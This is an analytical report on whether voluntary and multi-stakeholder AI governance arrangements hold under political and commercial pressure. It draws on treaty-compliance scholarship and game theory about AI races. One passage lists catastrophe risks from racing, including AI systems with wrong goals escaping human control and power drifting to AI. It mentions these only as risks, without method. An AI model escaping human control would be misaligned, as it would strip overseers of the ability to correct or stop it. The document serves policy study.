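# The durability of cooperative and multi-stakeholder AI governance under political pressure

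## The agreements and bodies in question, and the pressures on them

Cooperative AI governance consists of the agreements, organisations and promises through which governments, companies and other groups try to manage advanced artificial intelligence together. Much of it is recent. The United Kingdom hosted the first global AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and most of what followed has no legal force, so a government or company that breaks its promises will usually not be taken to court or fined. With so little enforcement, it matters whether an arrangement is durable, meaning that its parties keep doing the burdensome things they agreed to after their incentive to stop has grown.

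### Kinds of arrangement

Summit declarations are the most visible kind of agreement. Leaders or ministers endorse a joint text that records intentions but creates no legal duty. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, traces the summit series from Bletchley to Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025; India hosted the next one in February 2026. On 9 November 2026, the French president convened a remote meeting that produced a newer text. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the governments say they share responsibility for building AI that is safe and widely available. Seven companies joined them. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the developers promise to disclose known risks and to plan ways to interrupt their models, but the French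 communiqué sets no timetable or penalties.

The Paris call is therefore partly a company pledge to governments. The best-known earlier pledge is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen developers signed in Seoul. According to the ITU report, they promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"), to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and to publish frameworks for handling severe risks.

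Developers have made other pledges to a single government. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists testing agreements between five developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. It also describes an executive order of June 2026 under which developers may give the US government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and its link to the testing agreements is unclear.

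Governments have also built bodies to test models, and ten of these belong to an international network. The network was formed in November 2024 to strengthen the science of evaluation, according to *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* from NIST, the US standards agency. The network produces shared methods, which developers can ignore.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies without a vote. Its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets up a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and report once a year, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets annually for up to two days. The resolution limits both to non-military AI and bars the panel from prescribing policy.

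Treaties, by contrast, legally bind those that ratify them. Signing only signals an intention, and ratification normally needs approval at home. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. According to the Council, the convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by its own member states. An October 2026 copy of the Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, shows 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. Although it is binding, the convention lets parties decide how to cover private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to them directly, while Ukraine reserved the right to take "other appropriate measures".

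The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice falls between a voluntary commitment and binding law. It describes how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's main AI statute. Chatham House, a London policy institute, calls the code non-binding and highly contested. Companies that decline to sign it are still subject to the Act.

The remaining arrangements are associations and clubs. Some mix governments and companies, such as the AI for Good Global Commission, where heads of state sit with the chief executives of Nvidia and Amazon. Others bring together states with a common economic interest, such as the US-led Pax Silica group, which works on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that ten of the group's governments made a further declaration in November 2026. China has promoted a World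 AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai.

| Arrangement | Date | Parties | Legal force | Main thing it asks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Governments at the first AI summit | None | Cooperate on the risks of advanced AI | ITU |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | 16 developers | None | Test models, protect weights, publish risk frameworks | ITU |
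| Council of Europe AI convention | September 2024 | 21 signatories, including the US, UK, EU and Japan | Binding on those that ratify, once in force | Keep AI use consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Dutch government's Treaty Database |
| International network of testing institutes | November 2024 | Government bodies from nine countries and the EU | None | Develop common testing methods | NIST |
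| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | July 2025 | Most major AI companies | Voluntary code under a binding law | Follow set practices on transparency, safety and security | Chatham House |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | August 2025 | All UN member states | Assembly resolution; reports and summaries bind nobody | Assess the evidence yearly and discuss it | UN General Assembly |
| Pax Silica | December 2025 | 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit | None | Secure technology supply chains | Tanner and colleagues |
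| US pre-release access framework | June 2026 | US government and willing developers | Voluntary | Give up to 30 days' access before release | Tanner and colleagues |
| AI for Good Global Commission | July 2026 | About 44 leaders, UN agency heads and executives | None | Help bring offline populations into the digital economy | Tanner and colleagues |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2026 | 29 countries | Founding agreement between states | Cooperate on AI innovation and capacity | Tanner and colleagues |
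| Paris call for AI safety and security | November 2026 | Governments and seven companies | None | Support independent assessment and report incidents | Libnanews |

### Who holds a vote, a seat or only a voice

An arrangement is multi-stakeholder when governments run or negotiate it together with companies, researchers or civil society. The term covers very unequal roles. Companies made the Seoul promises themselves, and their executives are full members of the AI for Good commission, but business, civil society and academia were observers in the drafting of the Council of Europe convention.

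The first UN Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, brought several of these ranks together. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 other organisations. The co-chairs had earlier spoken of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), so the attendance figures are somewhat uncertain.

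Only governments vote in the General Assembly, which created the Dialogue and appoints the panel's members from a list that the Secretary-General recommends. The Assembly may decide in its eighty-second session whether either body continues. Its president names the Dialogue's two co-chairs, who choose the main topics and write the summary. In 2026 the co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia.

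Every government also has a seat on equal terms, and companies, universities and campaign groups can speak. CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* notes that these groups needed accreditation and that nobody could attend purely as an individual. In the thematic sessions, both governments and other groups had to sign up in advance to speak. The United Nations described the ideas that emerged as material "for consideration" in the co-chairs' summary. On the second afternoon, the programme in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* gave ninety minutes to heads of delegation and other senior officials, then ninety minutes to a mixed plenary.

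These ranks matter because the groups want different things. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The resolution expects only one text to be negotiated, a set of "common understandings" on priorities. It leaves that to consultations among governments in the Dialogue's second year, which need only take other groups' contributions into account. Five civil society coalitions complained in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) that direct engagement with governments "remained limited". They have an interest in saying so, but the rules also give groups other than governments a limited role.

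The Dialogue requires very little of its participants, so they have few commitments to break. A government could send junior officials, stay away, or withhold money from the process, which the resolution funds from existing resources and voluntary contributions. None of this would put a rival at a disadvantage. Defection, in the sense of breaking a commitment to gain an advantage over those who keep it, is possible only when the commitment is burdensome to keep.

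### What could push a party to defect

Rivalry between the United States and China puts pressure mainly on governments. Chatham House describes both countries as racing for an AI system that would give its owner a strategic advantage no rival could match. If they agreed to limit training, either could gain a lead by letting its developers continue, openly or in secret, and each would know the other had the same temptation. Each also has its own reason to avoid a binding limit. According to Chatham House, the United States gains little from an international limit because it can regulate at home if it chooses, while China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to model weights and training processes.

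Smaller states are customers in the same rivalry. A government that depends on foreign chips and models has a reason to defect by dropping a rule its supplier dislikes, because it would gain access in return. In a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, participants said many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance about future access to American models after the US government held up the release of one, Fable 5.

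A change of government creates a different problem, because new leaders inherit promises they did not make. Breaking those promises gives them more freedom to act and shows voters that they have rejected the last administration's approach. In June 2026 President Trump rescinded and replaced a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security, and Chatham House points to US withdrawals from climate accords and the World Health Organization. Agreements that have been signed but not ratified look especially vulnerable. The United States signed the Council of Europe convention in September 2024, under President Biden, and a successor who dislikes it need only leave it unratified.

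Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, compete for customers and capital, and this commercial pressure would exist even if every government were friendly. Testing delays a release, and strict security slows engineers down. A developer that quietly cut back on either could launch sooner, win customers and look stronger to investors, while competitors that kept their promises accepted the delays. Secrecy makes this easier, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN body described above, finds that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

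Lobbying can make defection unnecessary. A company that persuades officials to soften a rule lowers its costs while still complying fully. Chatham House cites reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in the four years to 2025, to $175 million. That total covers the whole industry's lobbying on all issues, so it measures capacity to influence policy, not success on AI. Governments also lobby, as when France and Germany, citing competitiveness, successfully pressed for weaker AI Act requirements on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which many applications run.

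Finally, a state can make demands on its own companies. A developer may have promised the public or another government not to allow certain uses of its model. Its own government may want those uses, and may be a large customer as well as a regulator. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. By defecting from its commitment, the company would keep its contracts and official goodwill. Unlike a firm chasing market share, it might break its promise reluctantly.

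Chatham House concludes from pressures like these that binding international coordination is difficult, if not impossible, under current conditions. That judgement is about whether states will make strong new agreements, so it leaves open whether the lighter ones in the table will hold.

### Why some parties can do more damage than others

According to the UN panel's report, AI development is concentrated in a few countries and companies. In 2025 the United States held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China held 15% and the rest of the world 10%. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models that year, compared with 35 in China and 13 everywhere else, so the two countries accounted for about 88% of the total. Private firms produced 91% of notable models. Some steps in the supply chain are even more concentrated, and a single company holds 80%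 or more of the world market: ASML in the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in making those chips and Nvidia in designing AI chips.

If every UN member promised not to train very large models without outside testing, the effect of one country breaking the promise would depend largely on its computing power. Little would change if the country had no large data centre, because it could not have trained such a model anyway. If the United States broke the promise, three quarters of the computing power in those clusters would be outside the arrangement, though both countries have one vote each in the General Assembly. Size matters in the same way for a hold-out, meaning a state or firm whose participation matters but which declines to join. It also matters when companies leave a pledge, since losing one leading developer out of sixteen signatories could matter more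 than losing several small ones.

Control of computing power can also help sustain an arrangement. A dominant supplier could refuse chips or cloud services to a party that broke its commitments, and the panel refers to the "coercive power" of withdrawing such support. But this threat works poorly against the supplier itself or its home government, which have the most power to do damage.

The argument has two limits. The panel's shares cover only known clusters, so they leave out any secret facilities. Computing power also matters less once a developer has published a model's weights, because others can then adapt the model for malicious purposes. The panel rates the developer's ability to prevent this as "almost none". A promise to restrict dangerous uses could therefore fail because of actors who could never have trained the model themselves.

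## What would count as evidence of durability

An agreement is durable if the parties keep to it when their incentive to stop grows. Until that incentive has grown, nobody can know whether they would continue to spend the money, accept the delays or give up the freedom of action they agreed to.

Durability is easy to confuse with survival, participation, compliance and depth. Survival means the organisation or agreement still exists. Participation is the number of parties that belong to it and turn up. Compliance is behaviour that matches what the parties promised, whatever their reason. Depth is how far a commitment requires parties to depart from what they would have done anyway. An arrangement can survive, keep all its members and have their full compliance without being durable.

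### A network that still meets

Suppose ten national institutes agree to test every major new AI model together before its release. After two years of testing, two governments decide that the tests are slowing their own developers down and tell their institutes to stop. Those developers make most of the models worth testing, so the other eight institutes soon stop too. All ten still send delegations to an annual conference, which still ends with a joint statement.

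This network has survived, and all its members still participate. Whether they comply depends on the founding text. They are all in breach if they promised to test models before release, but they comply fully if they promised only to "cooperate on the science of testing", because the conference satisfies that promise. Depth has fallen to almost nothing, since officials who work on AI would probably meet without the network. The network was not durable, because its members dropped the demanding part of their cooperation soon after it became harder to sustain.

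The verdict would be different if the institutes had stopped because an independent laboratory had begun to run equally good tests. They would have given up work that nobody needed, and the episode would be weak evidence about durability. Ten years of testing models together would show compliance, but it would not prove durability if no government had objected in that time. Counting members and meetings cannot distinguish these cases. The attendance figures for the first UN Global Dialogue, for instance, measure only participation.

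### Whether high compliance is good news

Scholars of treaties have argued for decades about what a good record of compliance shows. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) explicitly assume that states generally tend to keep their treaties, and deny that anyone could verify this. They know of nobody who has produced evidence for the international lawyer Louis Henkin's claim that "almost all nations observe almost all principles of international law" almost all of the time. Iraq respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and it is unclear how a researcher should score that record. They reject the opposite generalisation, that states break treaties whenever doing so serves their interests, on the same grounds.

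They do give reasons for finding the assumption plausible. Following an existing rule saves officials from recalculating costs and benefits. Governments negotiate treaties over years, so the result usually reflects their interests to some degree. Governments also feel obliged to keep their word.

Their next premise is that lapses are seldom deliberate. Treaty language is often ambiguous, some governments lack the money or expertise to do what they promised, and large economic changes take time. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half of its members had fully complied with the requirement to report their consumption. Most of the others were developing countries that could not comply without technical help. If lapses usually have such causes, assistance and clearer rules should do more good than punishment.

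Chayes and Chayes also cite a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane, who searched two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty theoretically interesting cases in which a commitment had become inconvenient and the government seriously considered breaking it. They take this as a sign that wilful violation is rare. For a study of durability, though, those forty cases are the relevant evidence, because commitments that never became inconvenient, however numerous, cannot show what a government does when one does.

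Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high and enforcement is rare. According to Simmons's review of the research, some leading realists, who explain state behaviour mainly by power and interest, accept this too. The dispute is about what these points imply.

High compliance with a treaty may mean that states promised little, because they choose their treaties and rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. Downs and colleagues compare states to a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsal time. If the orchestra switches to easier music, it will make as few mistakes as before, and someone who counts only mistakes will conclude that rehearsals are useless. To find out how much states promised, a researcher has to estimate the treaty's depth, for example by comparing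 its requirements with what the parties were doing when they signed, or with the trend in the years before. Downs and colleagues admit that either estimate is crude.

They argue that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because a party gains more by cheating on them. In their model of tariff cuts, two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%.

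Much of the evidence comes from arms control. The SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union limited launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%, so complying with it was easy. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was much more ambitious, and its parties broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers weighed almost 36,000 tons each, above the limit of 33,000, and Japan built ships much larger than it had announced. Neither ambiguity in the treaty nor a lack of capacity to comply can explain these violations.

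The two sides read the Montreal Protocol in opposite ways. Chayes and Chayes describe a regime that grew from a 1985 convention with no substantive obligations into a 50% cut in one group of chemicals, and by 1990 into a complete phase-out. Downs and colleagues point out that most of the emissions reduction came before ratification, so the protocol may have recorded what polluters were already willing to do. Both accounts could be right if an easy first step made it possible to agree on harder ones.

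No evidence could count against the argument about depth if every treaty that states keep is judged afterwards to have been shallow, so researchers need to estimate depth before they look at compliance. One awkward case for Downs and colleagues is the START agreement, which cut accountable American and Soviet warheads by about 40% with no significant enforcement provisions. They reply that the political system that had built the Soviet arsenal was disappearing, so it is hard to say what would have happened without a treaty. They also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for compliance than enforcement and dispute resolution combined.

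They argue convincingly that a high rate of compliance does not show how parties would treat a more demanding promise. They also expect many important future agreements to need enforcement, though they accept that some demanding ones have worked with little enforcement. This broader forecast is based on fewer cases.

The Seoul promise to red-team models was shallow for any developer that was already doing so when it signed, and such a developer's continued testing would not show that the promise had any effect.

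### Selection effects

The Seoul example also involves a selection effect, the distortion that arises when those who join an agreement already meant to do what it requires. Political scientists have measured it most carefully in monetary law. Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty promise not to restrict current payments to and from foreigners, such as payments for imports. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that countries that had made this promise were up to 27 percentage points less likely than others to impose restrictions.

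Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined the same data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before signature, so the good behaviour began before the legal commitment. This is partly because the Fund's staff first pressed governments to remove restrictions and usually urged them to sign only afterwards. Since signatories already differed from other countries before they signed, simply comparing the two groups cannot show how much signing itself changed behaviour.

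The usual remedy is to control for whatever affects both signing and later behaviour, but nobody can directly measure how committed a government is to open markets. Von Stein therefore modelled the two decisions together and estimated how far their unmeasured causes were related. For signatories the correlation was about −0.53, which means that the unmeasured factors that made a country more likely to sign also tended to make it less likely to impose restrictions. She concludes that the treaty mostly screened for countries already inclined to comply, and that the commitment itself did little to constrain them.

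Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, argue that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. If breaking a formal promise damages a government's reputation, only governments that expect to comply will sign, and fear of that damage will restrain them later. Compliance before signing may also be an effect of the treaty, because a government that plans to sign has a reason to prepare.

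They also dispute the statistics. By their account, von Stein's method still leaves an effect of about 13 percentage points, and most of the gap between 13 and 27 comes from technical choices unrelated to selection. They paired signatories with similar non-signatories. The two countries in each pair had imposed restrictions in the same number of the previous four years and were similar on measures such as openness to foreign capital. They found matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely than their matches to restrict payments (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 43.1).

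That interval is wide, and Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge that matching assumes away unmeasured differences, which were central to von Stein's concern. The treaty probably had some effect, but its size is very uncertain. The estimate also covers only the first year after signature and averages across countries with and without financial strain. It supports the idea that a formal promise can change behaviour, but it cannot show how well a ten-year-old promise holds up in a crisis.

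Selection is likely to be stronger for AI commitments, because companies choose whether to join a voluntary pledge and a government that wants many signatories has a strong incentive to approach willing companies first. Companies that did not sign are therefore a poor comparison group unless they resembled the signatories before the pledge.

### What each claim about durability needs

People who call an agreement durable may mean that it has lasted, that it lasted because of its design, or that it will last under stronger pressure. These claims need different evidence.

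To show that an arrangement has lasted, a researcher needs a record of what the parties promised, the date they came under pressure, and an account of what they did afterwards, preferably by someone else. The promise has to be specific enough for a breach to be identifiable. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to place early-warning radars along the edge of their territory, facing outwards. When the Soviet Union built one about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, the United States could cite that clause. After years of argument, the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Chayes and Chayes note that the American government never seriously pursued withdrawal in the meantime. A treaty can therefore survive a serious breach if the parties restore the central bargain.

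The researcher must also identify the pressure without looking at how the party responded. Otherwise they may decide that every arrangement that held faced little pressure and every one that failed faced a great deal.

The claim that design made the difference also needs a comparison case, either a similar party that faced the same pressure without having made the promise or the same parties under different rules. Oil tankers are an example of the second. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, and actual discharges were three to thirty times the limit. Regulators then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. Downs and colleagues report that compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space.

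The industry and the aim were the same before and after, so the new rules are a good candidate for the cause, but the comparison doesn't show which part of them mattered. An inspector could see whether a ship had the tanks, and a port could detain a ship that lacked them, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. The case can therefore be used to argue for either transparency or penalties.

A claim that an arrangement will survive stronger pressure than it has faced is a forecast, and no past record can fully establish it. The best support would be a series of cases in which the parties carried on as pressure rose step by step, together with a reason to expect the same at the next step. If a company kept testing its models when this delayed a release by a week, that is some evidence that it would keep testing through a two-week delay, but very little evidence that it would do so through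 a six-month delay while a competitor takes its customers.

### What thirty years without a collapse can prove

A short record supports only a weak forecast, even if it includes no collapses. Suppose that six arrangements have each existed for five years without collapsing, for a total of thirty arrangement-years. If each arrangement has the same chance *p* of collapsing in any year, and collapses are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^30.

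The chance of a clean record falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%, so at 95% confidence the record rules out annual failure rates above roughly 10% but leaves all lower rates possible. An arrangement with a 9.5% annual failure rate has about a 37% chance (0.905^10) of surviving ten years. The true chance could also be close to 100%, because thirty arrangement-years are too few to tell the difference. Showing at the same level of confidence that ten-year survival is at least 90% would take about 285 arrangement-years without a collapse.

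The eleven AI governance arrangements in the previous section's table had a combined age of about fourteen years by November 2026. Even if all of them were still intact, by the same calculation their annual failure rate could be as high as 19%, which would give each one only a 12% chance of surviving ten years.

These figures are too optimistic because they assume that arrangements fail independently. A war over Taiwan or a sharp change in American policy could put pressure on all six at once. For shocks of that kind, the record provides only five tests, one for each calendar year, rather than thirty. Five years without a general collapse are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a 45% annual chance of one, and at that rate the chance of avoiding one for ten years is about one in 400. The record alone cannot rule out a risk that high, though few people would think it likely. In practice, some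 pressures affect one arrangement and others affect many, so the right bound lies between the two calculations. If no large shock happened during the five years, the record doesn't show how the arrangements would cope with one.

The calculation also depends on what counts as a collapse. The imagined network of institutes would count as having survived another year each time it held its conference. Survival statistics for older treaties and organisations cover much longer periods but have the same problem.

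### Four outcomes

Counting the arrangements that survived leaves out most of what matters, so it is better to group those that have come under pressure by what happened to their most demanding commitments.

| Outcome | Meaning | In the imagined network |
|---|---|---|
| Held | Parties still do the costly things they promised, at about the original depth | Institutes go on testing models together before release, although some governments want them to stop |
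| Diluted | The arrangement continues, but the parties have reduced, postponed or blurred what it requires | Institutes test fewer models, or test them only after release |
| Dormant | The organisation still exists formally but no longer does its main work | Institutes hold the annual conference and run no joint tests |
| Abandoned | The parties have ended the arrangement, or enough of them have left that it cannot work | Institutes leave, or their governments close the network |

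An arrangement that has met no pressure belongs in none of these rows. It is untested, however well it is running.

The boundary between holding and dilution is the hardest to draw, because some changes don't weaken an arrangement. Chayes and Chayes argue that treaties have to adapt if they are to last, and many contain procedures for updating technical rules without a new ratification. An arrangement has held if the parties still bear a comparable burden for the same purpose. If the institutes replaced an outdated test with a harder one, their arrangement would have held. Dilution can also occur without any change to the text. In the 1980s the Reagan administration proposed a new reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that would have allowed it to develop missile defences in space. Congress insisted on the traditional reading. Had the administration prevailed, the same text would have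 prohibited much less.

Outcomes can also differ between parties, and some parties matter far more than others, so anyone who judges that an arrangement held should name the parties that kept to it.

Researchers can establish that an arrangement has lasted only after watching how it responds to pressure. By then it may be too late to strengthen the arrangement, and with advanced AI the first serious failure could be very harmful. Officials who must decide sooner will have to rely on forecasts.

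Researchers can make better forecasts of durability if they collect evidence early. They can study how governance arrangements respond to small pressures, which usually come before large ones, and how completed cases in other fields turned out. They can also record now what a developer tests, how long the tests take and who checks them, and specify which later changes would count as dilution. When a competitor releases a stronger model after less testing, researchers can use that record to check whether the developer has shortened its own tests.

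## Why parties break cooperative agreements, and when they do not

A government that could gain by secretly breaking an agreement may still keep it if it expects the other parties to find out and respond in kind. Game theory can show how much a government must value the future for that expectation to restrain it.

### When the threat of retaliation is enough

In the simplest model, two parties decide each period whether to keep an agreement, and the number of periods is not fixed. Each receives *R* if both keep it and *P* if neither does. A party that defects alone receives *T*, and the party it cheats receives *S*. If *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, the parties face a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but in any single period each does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

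Repetition can change this. Suppose each party cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a party gives to the next period relative to the present one. A party that always cooperates receives *R* + *dR* + *d*²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − *d*). A party that defects receives *T* once and *P* in every later period, a total of *T* + *dP*/(1 − *d*). Cooperating pays at least as well as defecting when

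*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

The top of the fraction is what a party gains in one period by cheating, and the bottom is how far its payoff falls once the other party responds. With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.50, so a party that values the next period at least half as much as the present one has no reason to cheat.

This assumes that the other party notices and responds after one period. If that takes *L* periods, the cheat collects *T* for all of them, and the condition becomes

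*d*^*L* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

If cheating takes four periods to discover and the payoffs are the same, *d* must be at least the fourth root of 0.50, about 0.84. A party with a *d* of 0.80 would keep the agreement if cheating were discovered after one period, but break it if cheating were discovered only after four.

A party also gives less weight to the future if the race might end before the other side can retaliate. Suppose there is a 15% chance in each period that the race ends for good, perhaps because one side is so far ahead that the other can no longer affect the outcome. A party that would otherwise have a weight of 0.95 now has a weight of 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.81. That is below the threshold of 0.84 for a four-period delay, so cooperation fails. Cutting the delay to three periods would lower the threshold to 0.79, and cooperation would survive. With a delay of one period,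 it would survive even a 47% chance per period that the race ends.

These figures are based on the assumption that the race ends by chance and that cheating does not make this more likely. If a party can win the race by cheating once, the victim may be unable to retaliate. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) makes this point about civil wars, where a faction that takes power can eliminate its opponents or weaken them permanently.

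An agreement's durability also depends on how it divides the gains, not only on its depth. Fearon derives a condition equivalent to the one with the detection delay and shows that lopsided deals are harder to enforce, because the party with the worse terms has more reason to leave. If cooperation gave one party 3.5 and the other 2.5, instead of 3 each, the second party's threshold with a one-period delay would rise from 0.50 to about 0.63. A party that would suffer badly without any agreement will accept worse terms.

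### Race or mutual assurance

All this assumes that a party would rather cheat alone than share in mutual restraint. If *R* is greater than *T*, each party prefers restraint as long as the other shows it too, which game theorists call a stag hunt or an assurance problem. No threat of retaliation is necessary, and the condition above holds for any value of *d*. A party may still defect if it fears the other will, because being the only one to show restraint is worse than racing alongside a rival. Inspections then serve mainly to reassure each party that the other is complying.

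*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that states developing advanced AI are in this position, or could be. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every kind of cognitive work. The paper first sets out the case for racing, whose supporters believe that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it could dominate every rival, that national security depends on who gets there first, and that other states are racing or soon will be. Some add that safety researchers need the most advanced models, both to study and to help with the research, so slowing down would delay safety work. On this view the payoffs are *T* = 4, *R* = 3, *P* = 2 and *S* = 0, a prisoner's dilemma in which each state should race.

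The two philosophers then revise these numbers. They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely:

- AI systems with the wrong goals could escape human control.
- Whoever controls a powerful system could misuse it.
- A state that feared losing could start a preventive war.
- Institutions could break down under a series of shocks.
- People could gradually hand over power to AI without any system malfunctioning.

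Technical work on making AI follow its developers' intentions directly addresses only the first of these. Safety tests are also much less useful to a state that cannot risk stopping after a bad result.

They next lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a small lead may not bring military dominance and a large one is hard to keep when rivals could steal a model's weights or sabotage data centres. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, which makes the game an assurance problem. Their reason for this last change is that states that cooperate can share safety research and may reduce the risk of war.

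The paper's payoffs are meant only to rank the outcomes, and that ranking depends heavily on the last step, which adds the benefits of successful cooperation. Before that step, *T* and *R* are both 3, *P* is 1 and *S* is 0, so racing is still at least as good as restraint whatever the rival does. Restraint becomes the better reply only once those benefits are added, and the paper does not address how likely successful cooperation is.

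Even in an assurance problem, a state needs some confidence that its rival will hold back. With the final payoffs, restraint is the better choice if the state thinks the chance of that is at least one in three. If mutual restraint were worth 3.2 instead of 5, the state would need to be about 83% confident.

The most serious objection to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument is that the rival may race anyway. Most of the danger would then remain, and a state that joined the race would at least reduce its chance of being dominated. They reply that no rival is certain to race, and that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race too. In 2025 they argued that an AGI race had not begun, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival were certain to race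 regardless.

Chatham House, by contrast, describes the United States and China as already racing. If so, the reply is weaker, because even with the final payoffs, a state does better to race if its rival is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a good case that a race would be dangerous for its winner, but they give less support for the claim that a state can safely hold back first.

### Why a long future can delay agreement

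In the repeated game, the parties have already agreed on terms. Real governments must first choose among many possible agreements, and they rarely prefer the same one. Fearon models this choice as a contest between two states over two deals. Each state favours a different deal but prefers either deal to none, and each can hold out in the hope that the other will give way. Once one concedes, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen terms.

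A long future helps with enforcement, because a cheat has more to lose from retaliation. It also makes the better deal more valuable, since the winner will enjoy it for longer, and it makes a delay of a year seem less costly. Both states therefore bargain harder. If neither gives way at once, the average delay in Fearon's model is

(*x* − *y*)/(*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]).

Here *x* and *y* are what the two deals are worth to one of the states, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs each state bears while there is no agreement, and *r* is the rate at which both discount the future. In Fearon's example, *x* = 1, *y* = 0 and both costs are 5. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the average delay is one year, and the states have a 63% chance of settling within that time. The average delay is two years at a rate of 5% and ten years at 1%.

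The same change can therefore make an agreement easier to reach but harder to enforce. The 15% chance that a race ends for good made the agreement in the earlier example unenforceable. If the two sides were bargaining over terms, that chance would also give both a reason to settle quickly. An agreement limited to two years should be easier to negotiate than a permanent one, but the threat of losing it is weaker.

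Fearon finds signs of hard bargaining in trade and arms control. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions in 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority expired. In a June 1955 memo, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely and that the United States should not give up this advantage for little in return. Fearon reads this as a decision to hold out for better terms, although both sides were paying for the arms race in the meantime.

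These cases cannot show that bargaining is usually the greater obstacle, because governments have little reason to negotiate seriously over a deal they expect to be unenforceable. As Fearon points out, researchers who study only serious negotiations will miss the agreements that fear of cheating prevented. When enforcement looks unlikely, he expects governments to discuss how monitoring might work, sign something vague or not bargain at all. Several AI declarations since 2023 are vague, although governments may also have signed them because they wanted nothing stronger.

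By contrast, Drezner (2000) found that enforcement problems, not bargaining problems, undermine economic sanctions that several countries impose together. Private traders evade the sanctions, or governments backslide on their promises. Whether enforcement or bargaining matters more probably varies between fields. Where companies have their own reasons to defect, as AI developers do, a government may struggle to keep its commitments even if it intends to.

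Fearon's result about delay also depends on his assumption that states can choose only between two deals. Standard models predict immediate agreement when negotiators can propose any compromise and know each other's interests. If they are unsure of those interests, long delays are possible but not inevitable.

### Gan's agreement clock

The repeated game also assumes that the time available to respond stays the same. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement in which that time shrinks. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, developed the model to test proposals such as one from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to pause frontier AI development from 2035 to 2040.

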